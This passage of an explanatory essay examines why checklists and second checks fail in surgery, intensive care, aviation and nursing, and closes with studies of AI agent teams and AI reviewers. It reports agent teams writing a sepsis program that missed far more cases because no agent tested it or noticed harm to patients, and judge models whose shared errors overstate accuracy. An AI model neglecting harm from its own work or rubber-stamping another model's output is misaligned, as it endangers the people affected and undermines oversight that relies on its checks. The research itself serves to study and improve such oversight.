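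The improvement occurred even though teams often missed at least one of the six safety measures the researchers tracked, which included antibiotics and sponge counts. Teams performed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and only 56.7% after it.

The results are harder to explain at one hospital, where complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams already performed all six measures for 94% of patients and this rate did not change. Better briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. The fall could also be due to chance, the Hawthorne effect, or some other improvement at the hospital. These explanations are hard to separate in a study that compares hospitals only with their own past. Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not a data collector was in the room, but staff could have known about the study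 in either case.

Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010 the provincial government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared patient outcomes in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with outcomes in the three months after. The 101 hospitals performed more than 100,000 procedures in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

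### How both results can be right

The studies disagree less than they first appear to. Urbach's range of uncertainty for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist is therefore very unlikely to have halved deaths in Ontario, but a 20% reduction is within the range and would save more than one life per thousand operations.

A checklist can also correct only the omissions a hospital makes. Suppose 4% of patients develop a wound infection if they receive an antibiotic on time, and 8% if they do not. A hospital that raises timely treatment from 56% to 83% of patients would cut infections from about 5.8% to 4.7%. A hospital that goes from 95% to 97% would cut them only from 4.2% to 4.1%, even if its teams used the checklist equally well.

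Urbach and colleagues did not measure how often Ontario's teams gave antibiotics on time, so it is unknown how much room there was for improvement. But many of the patients already faced little risk. About 61% had outpatient surgery, and a fifth of the procedures were on the eye.

The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In Haynes's study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told the leaders where their hospital's care was deficient, helped with training and visited every site. The study covered only one to four operating rooms per hospital. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational program, but the province did not require team training. Ontario hospitals typically had a coordinator, often a nurse, who judged whether the team had completed the checklist, and the government published the totals.

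Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted those totals in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The audits make this doubt reasonable, but if people credit the checklist with every success and blame every failure on poor use, no result could count against it. Urbach and colleagues also raise the simpler possibility that the checklist is less effective than earlier studies suggested.

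A randomized trial is a better way to settle this. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) studied two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties, one at a time in random order. Specialties that had not yet started served as a comparison, which helps separate the checklist's effect from any general improvement over the trial's ten months.

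Patients had complications after 19.9% of the 2,212 operations without the checklist and 11.5% of the 2,263 with it. The average hospital stay was 0.8 days shorter with the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial covered only five specialties, and staff knew when they had begun using the checklist, but it is still the strongest evidence here that introducing a checklist can prevent harm.

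### Do patients do better when teams finish the list?

Patients whose teams complete the checklist do better than those whose teams skip it, as we would expect if the checks themselves protect patients. But part of the difference comes from which patients get a complete checklist. In a study by van Klei and colleagues, cited by Urbach and colleagues, teams at a Dutch hospital fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the hospital had a checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete one and 57% higher for patients with none.

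Teams probably skipped the checklist more often with sicker patients and in emergencies, since leaving a form blank should not make an operation more dangerous than it was before the form existed. If so, patients with complete checklists were healthier than average, which explains much of the 77% reduction.

Mayer and colleagues followed 6,714 patients at five National Health Service hospitals, where teams completed all three stages of the checklist 62.1% of the time. After adjusting for each patient's predicted risk, they found that the odds of a complication were 43% lower when teams completed all three stages than when they completed none. Partial completion had no clear benefit, and the researchers found no effect on deaths. They estimate that full completion for every patient would prevent 14% of complications, but say the true figure is probably lower because teams that finish checklists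 may also be more careful in other ways.

Another problem is that the sign-out comes at the end of the operation, so a team may skip it when the operation has gone badly. In that case, the complication caused the incomplete checklist, not the other way around.

Newer research does little to resolve these questions. The video studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how teams used the checklist but not patient outcomes, and the recent review *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* relies heavily on the earlier landmark trials.

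### Infections in intensive care

A similar dispute arose over another well-known checklist. Patients in intensive care often have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* cites an estimate of 82,000 such infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

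Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, described a Michigan program that had staff wash their hands, use sterile barriers and take other precautions. According to *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units recorded no infections.

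Early accounts credited the program's success to a "simple checklist". *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* recounts how Mary Dixon-Woods, a social scientist, and colleagues later rejected this as a myth. In their view, the program worked as a complex social intervention that depended heavily on its setting.

*Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that, along with the list, each of the 103 units had a team that included a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, and a doctor and a nurse from the unit. The team leaders received coaching, joined regular conference calls and met their counterparts from across the state twice a year. The teams could matter because a nurse who sees a doctor skip a precaution is in a stronger position to object if another doctor and a senior manager are publicly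 committed to the program.

From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in more than 200 intensive care units through a program called Matching Michigan. Infection rates in adult units fell by about 60%. But in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) suggest that the program may not have reduced rates any faster than they were already falling. They interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units, 17 of which were in the program, and classed 11 as "Low Impact".

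The English program set out to copy both Michigan's technical and behavioral measures, so adding behavioral measures to a checklist does not guarantee success. A hospital can appoint a leader and hold meetings as a formality, just as a team can tick a box without doing the check.

The infection rates also need caution. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units differed considerably in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes more blood samples may find more infections, so a low rate can reflect clean catheters or little testing. England later set up a standard system for counting infections. Michigan's program compared units with their own past and had no control group, so some of the improvement could have happened without the program.

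### When a visible step produces care

Haugen's trial and the antibiotic results are hard to reconcile with the claim that all checklists are theater. They are also consistent with the audits, because a team can do half of a checklist and still correct an important omission.

A checklist item can help only if teams sometimes miss the step and are able to correct the omission. In Haynes's study, 44% of patients did not receive antibiotics appropriately before the checklist was introduced. The checklist prompted teams to ask about antibiotics, but moving the drug into the operating room also made it easier to give the dose on time. An item that covers a step teams already complete 99% of the time can help much less, and people may stop paying attention to it over many operations.

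Timing also matters, because the people who have the information must be present while there is still time to act on it. In Graz, the most common fault observers noted was a time-out held before the whole team had arrived.

The team also has to compare its answer with a reliable source. In Salgado's recordings, teams checked the procedure against the patient's consent form in only 69% of cases. People who confirm the operation from memory may all agree on the wrong one, so Patient Safety Solutions recommends that everyone look at the consent form and the patient's history. If the answers do not match, the operation has to wait. A time-out has failed if it continues after someone mentions the wrong site, even if the team completes every item.

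Flinders shows that a hospital can bring practice closer to the record. Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff, and changed the process in response to their comments. Over five rounds of observation, compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%, though the observers' presence may account for some of the increase. Staff said they felt patients were safer, but this is weaker evidence than a fall in complications. The patient notes could not have shown the improvement because they already showed 100% compliance at the start.

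## How attention leaves a repeated check

At the hospital in Graz, observers could see that a time-out had gone wrong when some of the team had not arrived. A failed check is harder to recognize when everyone is present, one person reads out every item and another answers. The second operator in the backup example ran the right command and wrote the right words, but had done this so often that they no longer read the output.

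Psychologists have studied two processes that can cause people to stop paying attention to a repeated check. One is automaticity, in which a well-practiced response follows its prompt without deliberate thought, and sometimes without the person looking at what they are checking. The other is the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Routine safety checks encourage both, since people repeat them many times and almost always find nothing wrong.

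### A correct reply about flaps that were not set

On August 20, 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid for Gran Canaria with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these panels, on the back and front edges of the wings, for takeoff to help the wings lift the aircraft at low speed. The aircraft was already stalling as it became airborne, rose no higher than 40 feet, and hit the ground about ten seconds later. Of the 172 people aboard, 154 died. *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the official report by Spain's civil aviation accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), compares what the pilots said with the recorded position of the flaps.

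The crew had already taxied out once that afternoon, with the flaps correctly at 11 degrees, but turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. About an hour later they prepared the aircraft again. They were late, and the cabin was hot. The first officer was reading out the after-start checklist, with only the flaps and slats item left, when the captain interrupted with an instruction to request permission to taxi. They did not go back to that item. They also skipped a briefing in which they should have reviewed the flaps.

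As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the first officer read the final checklist items aloud. He or she said "eleven" for the flap setting the crew had entered, then "eleven" again for the indicator that displays the actual angle. The flight data recorder had recorded a flap angle of 0 degrees since the start of the second taxi. Because the indicator takes its readings from independent sensors on the two wings, the investigators thought it very unlikely that it had displayed 11. They concluded that the first officer had not really checked it. The captain should have verified the answers but was steering onto the runway and had to look outside. A takeoff warning should then have sounded but did not, and the investigators could not establish why.

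At Spanair, the first officer normally moved the flap lever when the captain asked for flaps. This time the captain never asked, so the usual prompt was missing. Ten minutes later, the final checklist items still prompted the usual reply, "eleven", which had been correct on the first taxi. Both pilots died, so CIAIAC could not interview them. It attributes the false reading to expectation bias, the tendency to see what one is used to seeing, and thinks that time pressure and the first officer's worry about the automatic throttle may have made it worse.

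*Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) reports that colleagues described the captain to investigators as "disciplined, precise and meticulous", which is evidence against blaming the accident on carelessness. CIAIAC cites a similar accident, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988 after the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps. During the checklists, the crew had reported that the lever was in the proper position and the indicators were correct.

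After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, human-factors researchers recommended that pilots answer checklist items with the actual value instead of "set" or "checked". The first officer's "eleven" was an answer of this kind. A number that changes from flight to flight is harder to give by rote, but a pilot can still give the expected number from memory.

### Replies without a look

Automaticity is usually an advantage. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, compares it to changing gears in a car, which experienced drivers do without thinking. If someone asked a pilot flying by hand why they had just moved the controls to the left, the pilot might be surprised that they had. Skilled flying requires many such adjustments, and nobody could attend to each one.

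A checklist is supposed to make the pilot stop and look, but running it also becomes a practiced skill. Barshi, a research psychologist at NASA, likens it to a song that people perform without paying attention to the words. For example, when one pilot says "landing gear", the other should look at the indicator lights and reply "down, three green". The gear is down on almost every flight, so a pilot who doesn't look saves a moment and still gives the same, correct reply.

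*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes several ways a pilot can answer a checklist item without verifying it. Pilots often set a control just before reaching it on the checklist, so they may answer from memory. That memory may be of an earlier flight, perhaps only a few hours before. A pilot may also look straight at a switch and see it in its usual position when it is not. Or the pilot may reply so automatically that they do not realize they have not looked.

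These failures also produce little feedback. A pilot who handles the controls badly feels the aircraft respond at once, but when a pilot skips checking a switch that is already in the right position, nothing happens. The habit of looking can fade over months without the pilot noticing. Good intentions may not prevent this, because the pilot has never seen the check fail.

In three paper-and-pencil experiments, psychologists tested whether routine itself can cause such errors. Volunteers proofread sets of multiplication problems as a stand-in for running a checklist. Some saw the problems in the same order in every set, while others saw them in a different order each time. In the first experiment, the psychologists measured proofreading times to see whether a fixed order encourages automatic reading. In the second, they added errors to the problems, and in the third, they alerted people to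 try to interrupt the routine. Volunteers found significantly more errors when the order varied or when they were alerted.

These experiments separate the effect of routine from the effects of laziness and time pressure, which is hard to do in a cockpit. The remedy is harder to apply there. An airline cannot simply shuffle its checklists, because some steps have to come before others and a fixed order helps pilots find their place after an interruption. Pilots also have to look away from the list to the instruments, whereas a multiplication problem contains everything the reader needs to find the mistake.

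Adding a movement is a simpler way to interrupt the routine. On one flight, a first officer pointed to each item on the overhead panel while calling it out. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) recommend the technique because it draws both pilots' attention to the item and slows them down slightly. They did not test it, and after enough flights a pilot might also point without looking.

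### When faults are rare

Even someone who does look may miss a fault if faults are uncommon. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes and partly challenges this experiment.

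Suppose a company carries out 10,000 checks, and 1% of the items checked have a fault. If the checkers miss 30% of the 100 faults, 30 get through, compared with 7 if they miss only 7%. The company has 10,000 completed boxes either way, and an auditor would struggle to notice the difference. Even with 30 missed faults, an auditor who reinspected 100 randomly chosen items that had passed would have only about a one in four chance of finding any.

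Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after correctly answering "nothing there" many times in a row, people stop searching sooner and sometimes give up before finding the target. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often did see the target, but too late to stop themselves from pressing the wrong key.

In the test, twenty volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 18 blurred gray objects. Each volunteer judged 1,400 pictures by pressing one key for "present" or another for "absent". Half the volunteers could also press a third key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

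| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first. So when tools were rarest, people who could change their answers caught more than half of the tools they had first missed. Response times also support Fleck and Mitroff's explanation. In the group that could not make corrections, people spent 161 milliseconds longer on the picture after a missed rare tool than on the picture before it, as if they had noticed their mistake.

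Fleck and Mitroff's data are too weak to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. Chance could explain that increase, but the group had only ten people, and each saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition. Wolfe and colleagues later reported that people still missed many rare targets when penalized for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff reply that those people may have waited before starting to search, or had too little extra time to overcome the habit of answering "absent". It is safer to conclude that hurried responses cause many of the misses, but perhaps not all.

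In the group that could not make corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% of the pictures without a tool when tools were common to 0.06% when tools were rarest. The discrimination of their check, which is the difference between the two chances of stopping, fell from about 0.89 to 0.69. Yet under the standard statistical model of such decisions, these averages are consistent with people telling the pictures apart equally well throughout but demanding more evidence before answering "present" when tools were rare. The calculation is rough because there were so few false alarms, and a habit of pressing "absent" could produce much the same pattern. Under either explanation, the searchers could still recognize a tool, which is one reason to think that planting test faults among real cases could help.

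How far this applies outside the laboratory depends on the pace of the work. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and read fewer than 100 a day, and that a large study of radiologists found that prevalence did not significantly affect their accuracy. Baggage screeners take three to five seconds per bag. A spoken checklist reply takes no longer, so it is probably closer to baggage screening.

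A second chance to catch a mistake also has to come before the consequences. A baggage screener who has just let a suspicious bag through can run the conveyor belt back, but an operator may realize that a backup was two years old only after deleting the database. A pause between the check and the deletion would give the operator time to catch the mistake, though it would not help if the operator had never looked at the date.

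Many real faults are far rarer than anything in these experiments. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by players of *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which people look for prohibited items in luggage. Players were less likely to detect rarer items, and the paper describes detection of the rarest as "catastrophically low". A logarithmic curve relating detection to frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency, such as from one bag in 100 to one in 1,000, lowers detection by the same number of percentage points.

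The game also separates how often any target appears from how often a particular target appears. Mitroff and Biggs give mammography as an example. About 0.5% of the images show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one specific sign of it. Similarly, an operator might see an old or undersized backup every few months but never see one on the wrong disk. Players of a phone game have less at stake than radiologists. They also get less practice recognizing the rarest items than common ones, so the curve may reflect unfamiliarity as well as low expectations. In ordinary work the two go together, and records of that work contain few examples of rare items from which a person or a model could learn.

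### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

In a NASA study, Dismukes and Berman examined how checklists and monitoring fail on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were failures to monitor the aircraft or make a required callout, 314 were in flying and managing the aircraft, and 194 were in the use of checklists.

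| Checklist deviation | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Skipping the setup that should come before the checklist | 48 |
| Responding without looking | 43 |
| Omitting an item, or doing it incorrectly or incompletely | 42 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Running the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the checklist | 13 |

At these airlines, pilots are supposed to set the controls in a memorized order and then use the checklist to confirm the most important ones. The most common deviation, seen in 48 cases, was to go straight to the checklist and set the controls while reading it. This saves time, but nobody checks the settings a second time, and the pilots may miss any control that is not on the list.

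"Responding without looking" includes cases where a pilot answers without looking and cases where a pilot looks but doesn't notice what is wrong. Berman and Dismukes describe a captain who answered "Closed" to the doors item while looking down at a flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain looked at an air supply switch and answered "On" when it was off. An observer who recorded only whether pilots looked would have counted that second check as properly done.

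Pilots or others, such as air traffic controllers, corrected 25 of 33 failures in coordination between the crew and air traffic control and 10 of 13 failures to call for a checklist, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. In these omissions, a pilot should have confirmed something, such as a new altitude the other pilot had entered, and did not. Dismukes and Berman suggest that people are more likely to catch a deviation with conspicuous consequences. If the altitude is right anyway, skipping the check has no visible effect on the flight.

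In a sample of 31 flights, 460 of 518 deviations had no discernible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as a system set incorrectly, which the crew then had to notice and correct. On one flight, a first officer entered two digits of a heading in the wrong order while the captain was busy taxiing and did not verify it. Neither pilot noticed, and Berman spoke up to reduce the risk of a conflict with other aircraft.

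Despite these errors, Dismukes and Berman stress that crews performed the vast majority of checks properly. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 prompts and replies, and a pilot could go wrong in several ways on each. Dismukes and Berman therefore estimate that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%, which is about normal for skilled work.

That estimate is reassuring about how often pilots carry out a step as written, but less so about how often they catch a fault, because there was usually no fault to catch. The 62 cases of incorrectly configured equipment are a better guide, and nobody corrected the problem in 30 of them. A crew can therefore do more than 99% of its steps properly and still leave about half of its configuration errors in place. These cases are still an imperfect guide, since some of the errors were minor and pilots may have corrected others without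 using a checklist.

The study has other limits. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same deviations. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at an item, and could have missed real lapses or recorded false ones. The pilots had agreed to be observed and may have been more careful than usual. Berman was also sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything.

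The study also cannot establish why the pilots did not look. Dismukes and Berman call their psychological explanations "somewhat speculative", and two of their findings fit those explanations poorly. Late flights did not have significantly more deviations, although the investigators in Madrid thought time pressure had contributed to that accident. Pilots in their first year in a position and aircraft type made about as many deviations as those with more experience, although one might expect practice to increase automaticity and therefore deviations. But only fifteen flights were late, and these airlines hired experienced pilots, so even a newcomer to an aircraft had probably run thousands of checklists on others.

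Crews and others caught only 18% of all deviations, although the other pilot should be the most effective protection against a missed check. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while first officers caught 12.1% of those made by captains. Berman, observing from the jumpseat, could not tell whether the second pilot had failed to notice the mistake or had noticed it and said nothing.

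## Why a second checker can add little

A second checker helps only if they notice what the first one missed. Pilots work in pairs, and many hospitals have a second nurse confirm drug doses, on the expectation that two people will rarely overlook the same fault. But in Dismukes and Berman's cockpit study, when one pilot made a mistake, the other usually did not correct it, and researchers have found similar problems in hospitals and in teams of AI agents.

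### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose the attentive operator in the backup example, who misses 10% of old or undersized backups, now needs a colleague to sign off on each deletion, and the colleague also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, so that one person's miss makes the other's no more likely, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of those backups.

But the colleague is busy, and 80% of the time simply accepts the operator's answer. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and c is the share of cases in which the second checker copies the first, then

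P(both miss) = m₁ × [c + (1 − c) × m₂]

Here that is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082. The pair misses 8.2% of the faults, compared with 10% for the operator alone, although every form now has two signatures.

Two people can also miss the same faults without copying, because some faults are hard to see or because both learned the same habits. If their miss rates are equal, the formula still works with c replaced by the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same faults. A colleague who checks every backup, but whose misses correlate at 0.8 with the operator's, adds no more than one who copies 80% of the time.

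A second checker may even make matters worse. If the operator relaxes because someone else will look, and starts missing 15% of the faults, the pair misses 12.3%, more than the operator used to miss alone. People tend to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané described it in a 1968 study of bystanders at emergencies.

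### What double-checking achieves in hospitals

Nurses can make a second check in two ways. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original prescription without seeing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse has already shared an answer or some other cue, such as the name of the drug.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) studied both at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most drugs and set out the steps.

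| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a double-check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Of these, independent | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where policy required a double-check, 92.5% of doses received a primed one and 1.0% an independent one. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the odds of an error were the same with and without a double-check, and the range for required checks includes 1. The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes,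 which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

These results do not rule out a benefit from required checks. Only 231 doses lacked a complete one, so the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The nurses may also have skipped checks on doses they considered safe, which would make double-checking look less useful than it was. The study included too few independent checks to establish whether those work.

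Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check. All but seven of those checks were also primed, so independence cannot explain the difference. A nurse who asks for help because a dose seems wrong may get more attention from a colleague than one who needs a routine signature. But nurses chose to double-check more often when they were not multitasking, so some of those doses may have been easier to get right. Others may have been given by careful nurses who would have made fewer errors anyway.

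If nurses asked for a second check on the doses they sensed were most likely to go wrong, the comparison would be biased the other way, and the true benefit could be larger than it appears. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of patients, nurses and circumstances, but they could not adjust for a nurse's unease about a dose, which an observer cannot record. The ranges for optional and required checks also overlap considerably, so the study does not establish that optional checks work better than required ones.

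A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. Westbrook and colleagues cite one in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient and the researchers planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found them, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. This suggests that a second nurse can help, although the groups were small and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. In some cases the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly offered reassurance.

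### Why nurses keep making primed checks

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes primed checks on three English children's wards and calls the process "performative at best". A researcher observed staff and families for 230 hours, and the team also carried out interviews. One nurse explained that a colleague holds up a bottle, names the drug and the amount, and "the other person just says, yes or no".

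The nurses checked this way because they were short of time and colleagues, and because many of the drugs and patients were familiar. One nurse, who had given the same dose for three shifts, said that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A nurse who assumes this would not catch a mistake made in preparing today's dose. A medication safety officer had asked one hospital's children's service whether it wanted to drop the two-nurse rule for oral medicines, and the service immediately said no.

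Nurses can also discuss an incorrect step during a double-check and still approve it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that staff could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses' check had included the incorrect step. Resuscitation is an extreme test because staff are rushed, but hospitals rely on second checks in those conditions too.

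*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip double-checking policies and how hospitals have tried to improve adherence. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made double-checking harder, and junior nurses hesitated to question senior ones. In one British children's hospital, nurses performed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time but calculated the dose independently in fewer than a third of cases.

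Only four of the studies tested ways to improve double-checking. An American rehabilitation hospital had the second nurse sign a sticker, and recorded double-checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72%, but the records did not show whether the checks were independent. In a Malaysian neonatal unit, where researchers watched covertly, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79.3% to 4.7% after lectures, posters and a new written procedure. Nurses had trouble finding a free colleague and were reluctant to interrupt one.

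The most encouraging program was in an American children's hospital, where staff added a check of infusion-pump settings to the pause before a procedure. Second checks rose from 0% to 90% of cases, and staff corrected four programming errors before the drugs reached patients.

Zhao and colleagues recommend independent checks, but there is little direct evidence for them. They note that none of the thirteen studies in an earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, compared error rates for independent and primed checks. Arithmetically, independent checks should miss fewer errors, but a hospital short of nurses may not be able to check every dose independently.

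### Responsibility in teams of agents

Developers also assign several agents to one job, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the agents less careful. In one task, the agents were told to write a program that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the test data, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445.

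In some runs, a single agent did the whole task. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models but only 1 to 5 points with the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore does not reliably make a team safer or less safe.

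To find out why teams did worse on the sepsis task, the researchers used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the gap to about 4 points.

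That adjustment suggests, but does not prove, that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Experiments that changed how the teams worked give more direct evidence. In some runs, the manager made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. This closed the sepsis gap on three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification for the whole team. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible did not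 reliably help either.

The agents' problem differs somewhat from that of two nurses sharing one check, who may each rely on the other. Each coding agent had its own part of the program, and nobody had the job of testing the whole. The researchers point out that developers often want agents to stay within an assigned task. A safety lead helps by taking on the missing job, but adding another nurse to a primed check would not have the same effect.

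### Independent verifier agents

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested something closer to an independent check. A builder agent wrote a program from a specification, along with its own tests. A verifier agent, using the same model in a fresh session, saw neither the builder's conversation nor its tests. It wrote tests from the specification before seeing the program, then read the program and added more.

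All the builder's programs were correct, so Sion and April measured how well each set of tests detected 46 faults planted in three small software services. Over five runs, the verifier's tests caught an average of 95.4% of the faults and the builder's caught 85.1%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. In one service, the builder wrote correct code to recognize a repeated payment request even if the user had started a new session, but did not test it, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it.

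The experiment's test software also had a defect. It called each test without inputs, so tests that needed inputs crashed on every program, good or bad. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April counted as invalid. If a company had released software only when it passed every test, the verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. A check with that many false alarms has a discrimination of at most 0.07, even if it stops every faulty program.

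A builder exposed the defect by replying that the failures came from the way the tests had been run, and it left its program unchanged. Sion and April then ran the tests properly. The verifier's advantage in finding faults became 11 to 0, but its tests would still have blocked eight of the 15 correct programs. Some tests were wrong, most often because they required behavior that the specification left open. An independent second checker can therefore still need someone to check its objections.

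### Can a model review its own work independently?

When a model reviews its own work in a fresh session, it need not see its earlier answer, which can stop it from copying that answer. But both sessions share the same training, so the reviewer still has the model's blind spots.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had the model that wrote them review the results. A second review in the same session, with the first review visible, found 22.7% of the errors, and only 21.0% of its findings were correct. A review in a fresh session found 27.1%, and 31.5% of its findings were correct. The second review resembles a primed check, as does a person's approval of an agent's change after reading only the agent's summary. But the fresh-session review was not significantly better than a single review in the original session, so the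 benefit of a fresh session is uncertain. Song also excluded some reviews because their records were unreliable.

Using a different model does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and checked their judgments against trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, if two reviewers with that correlation each miss 10% of faults, about 6% of faults get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

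*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge model can overstate the accuracy of the model it is grading. If both make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Such overstatement was especially common when both models came from the same company or family.

A less similar reviewer may also be a worse one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models solve 116 programming problems and review the solutions without running them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4%, and reviewing its own solutions did not change that rate. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the rate fell to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed three solutions and broke 13. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% alone, 84.5% after reviewing its own solutions, and 89.7% after Claude reviewed them. Sion and April likewise found that a GPT-5.5 verifier caught fewer planted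 faults than one using the builder's own model, though they could not tell whether this was because GPT-5.5 came from a different company or because it was less capable.

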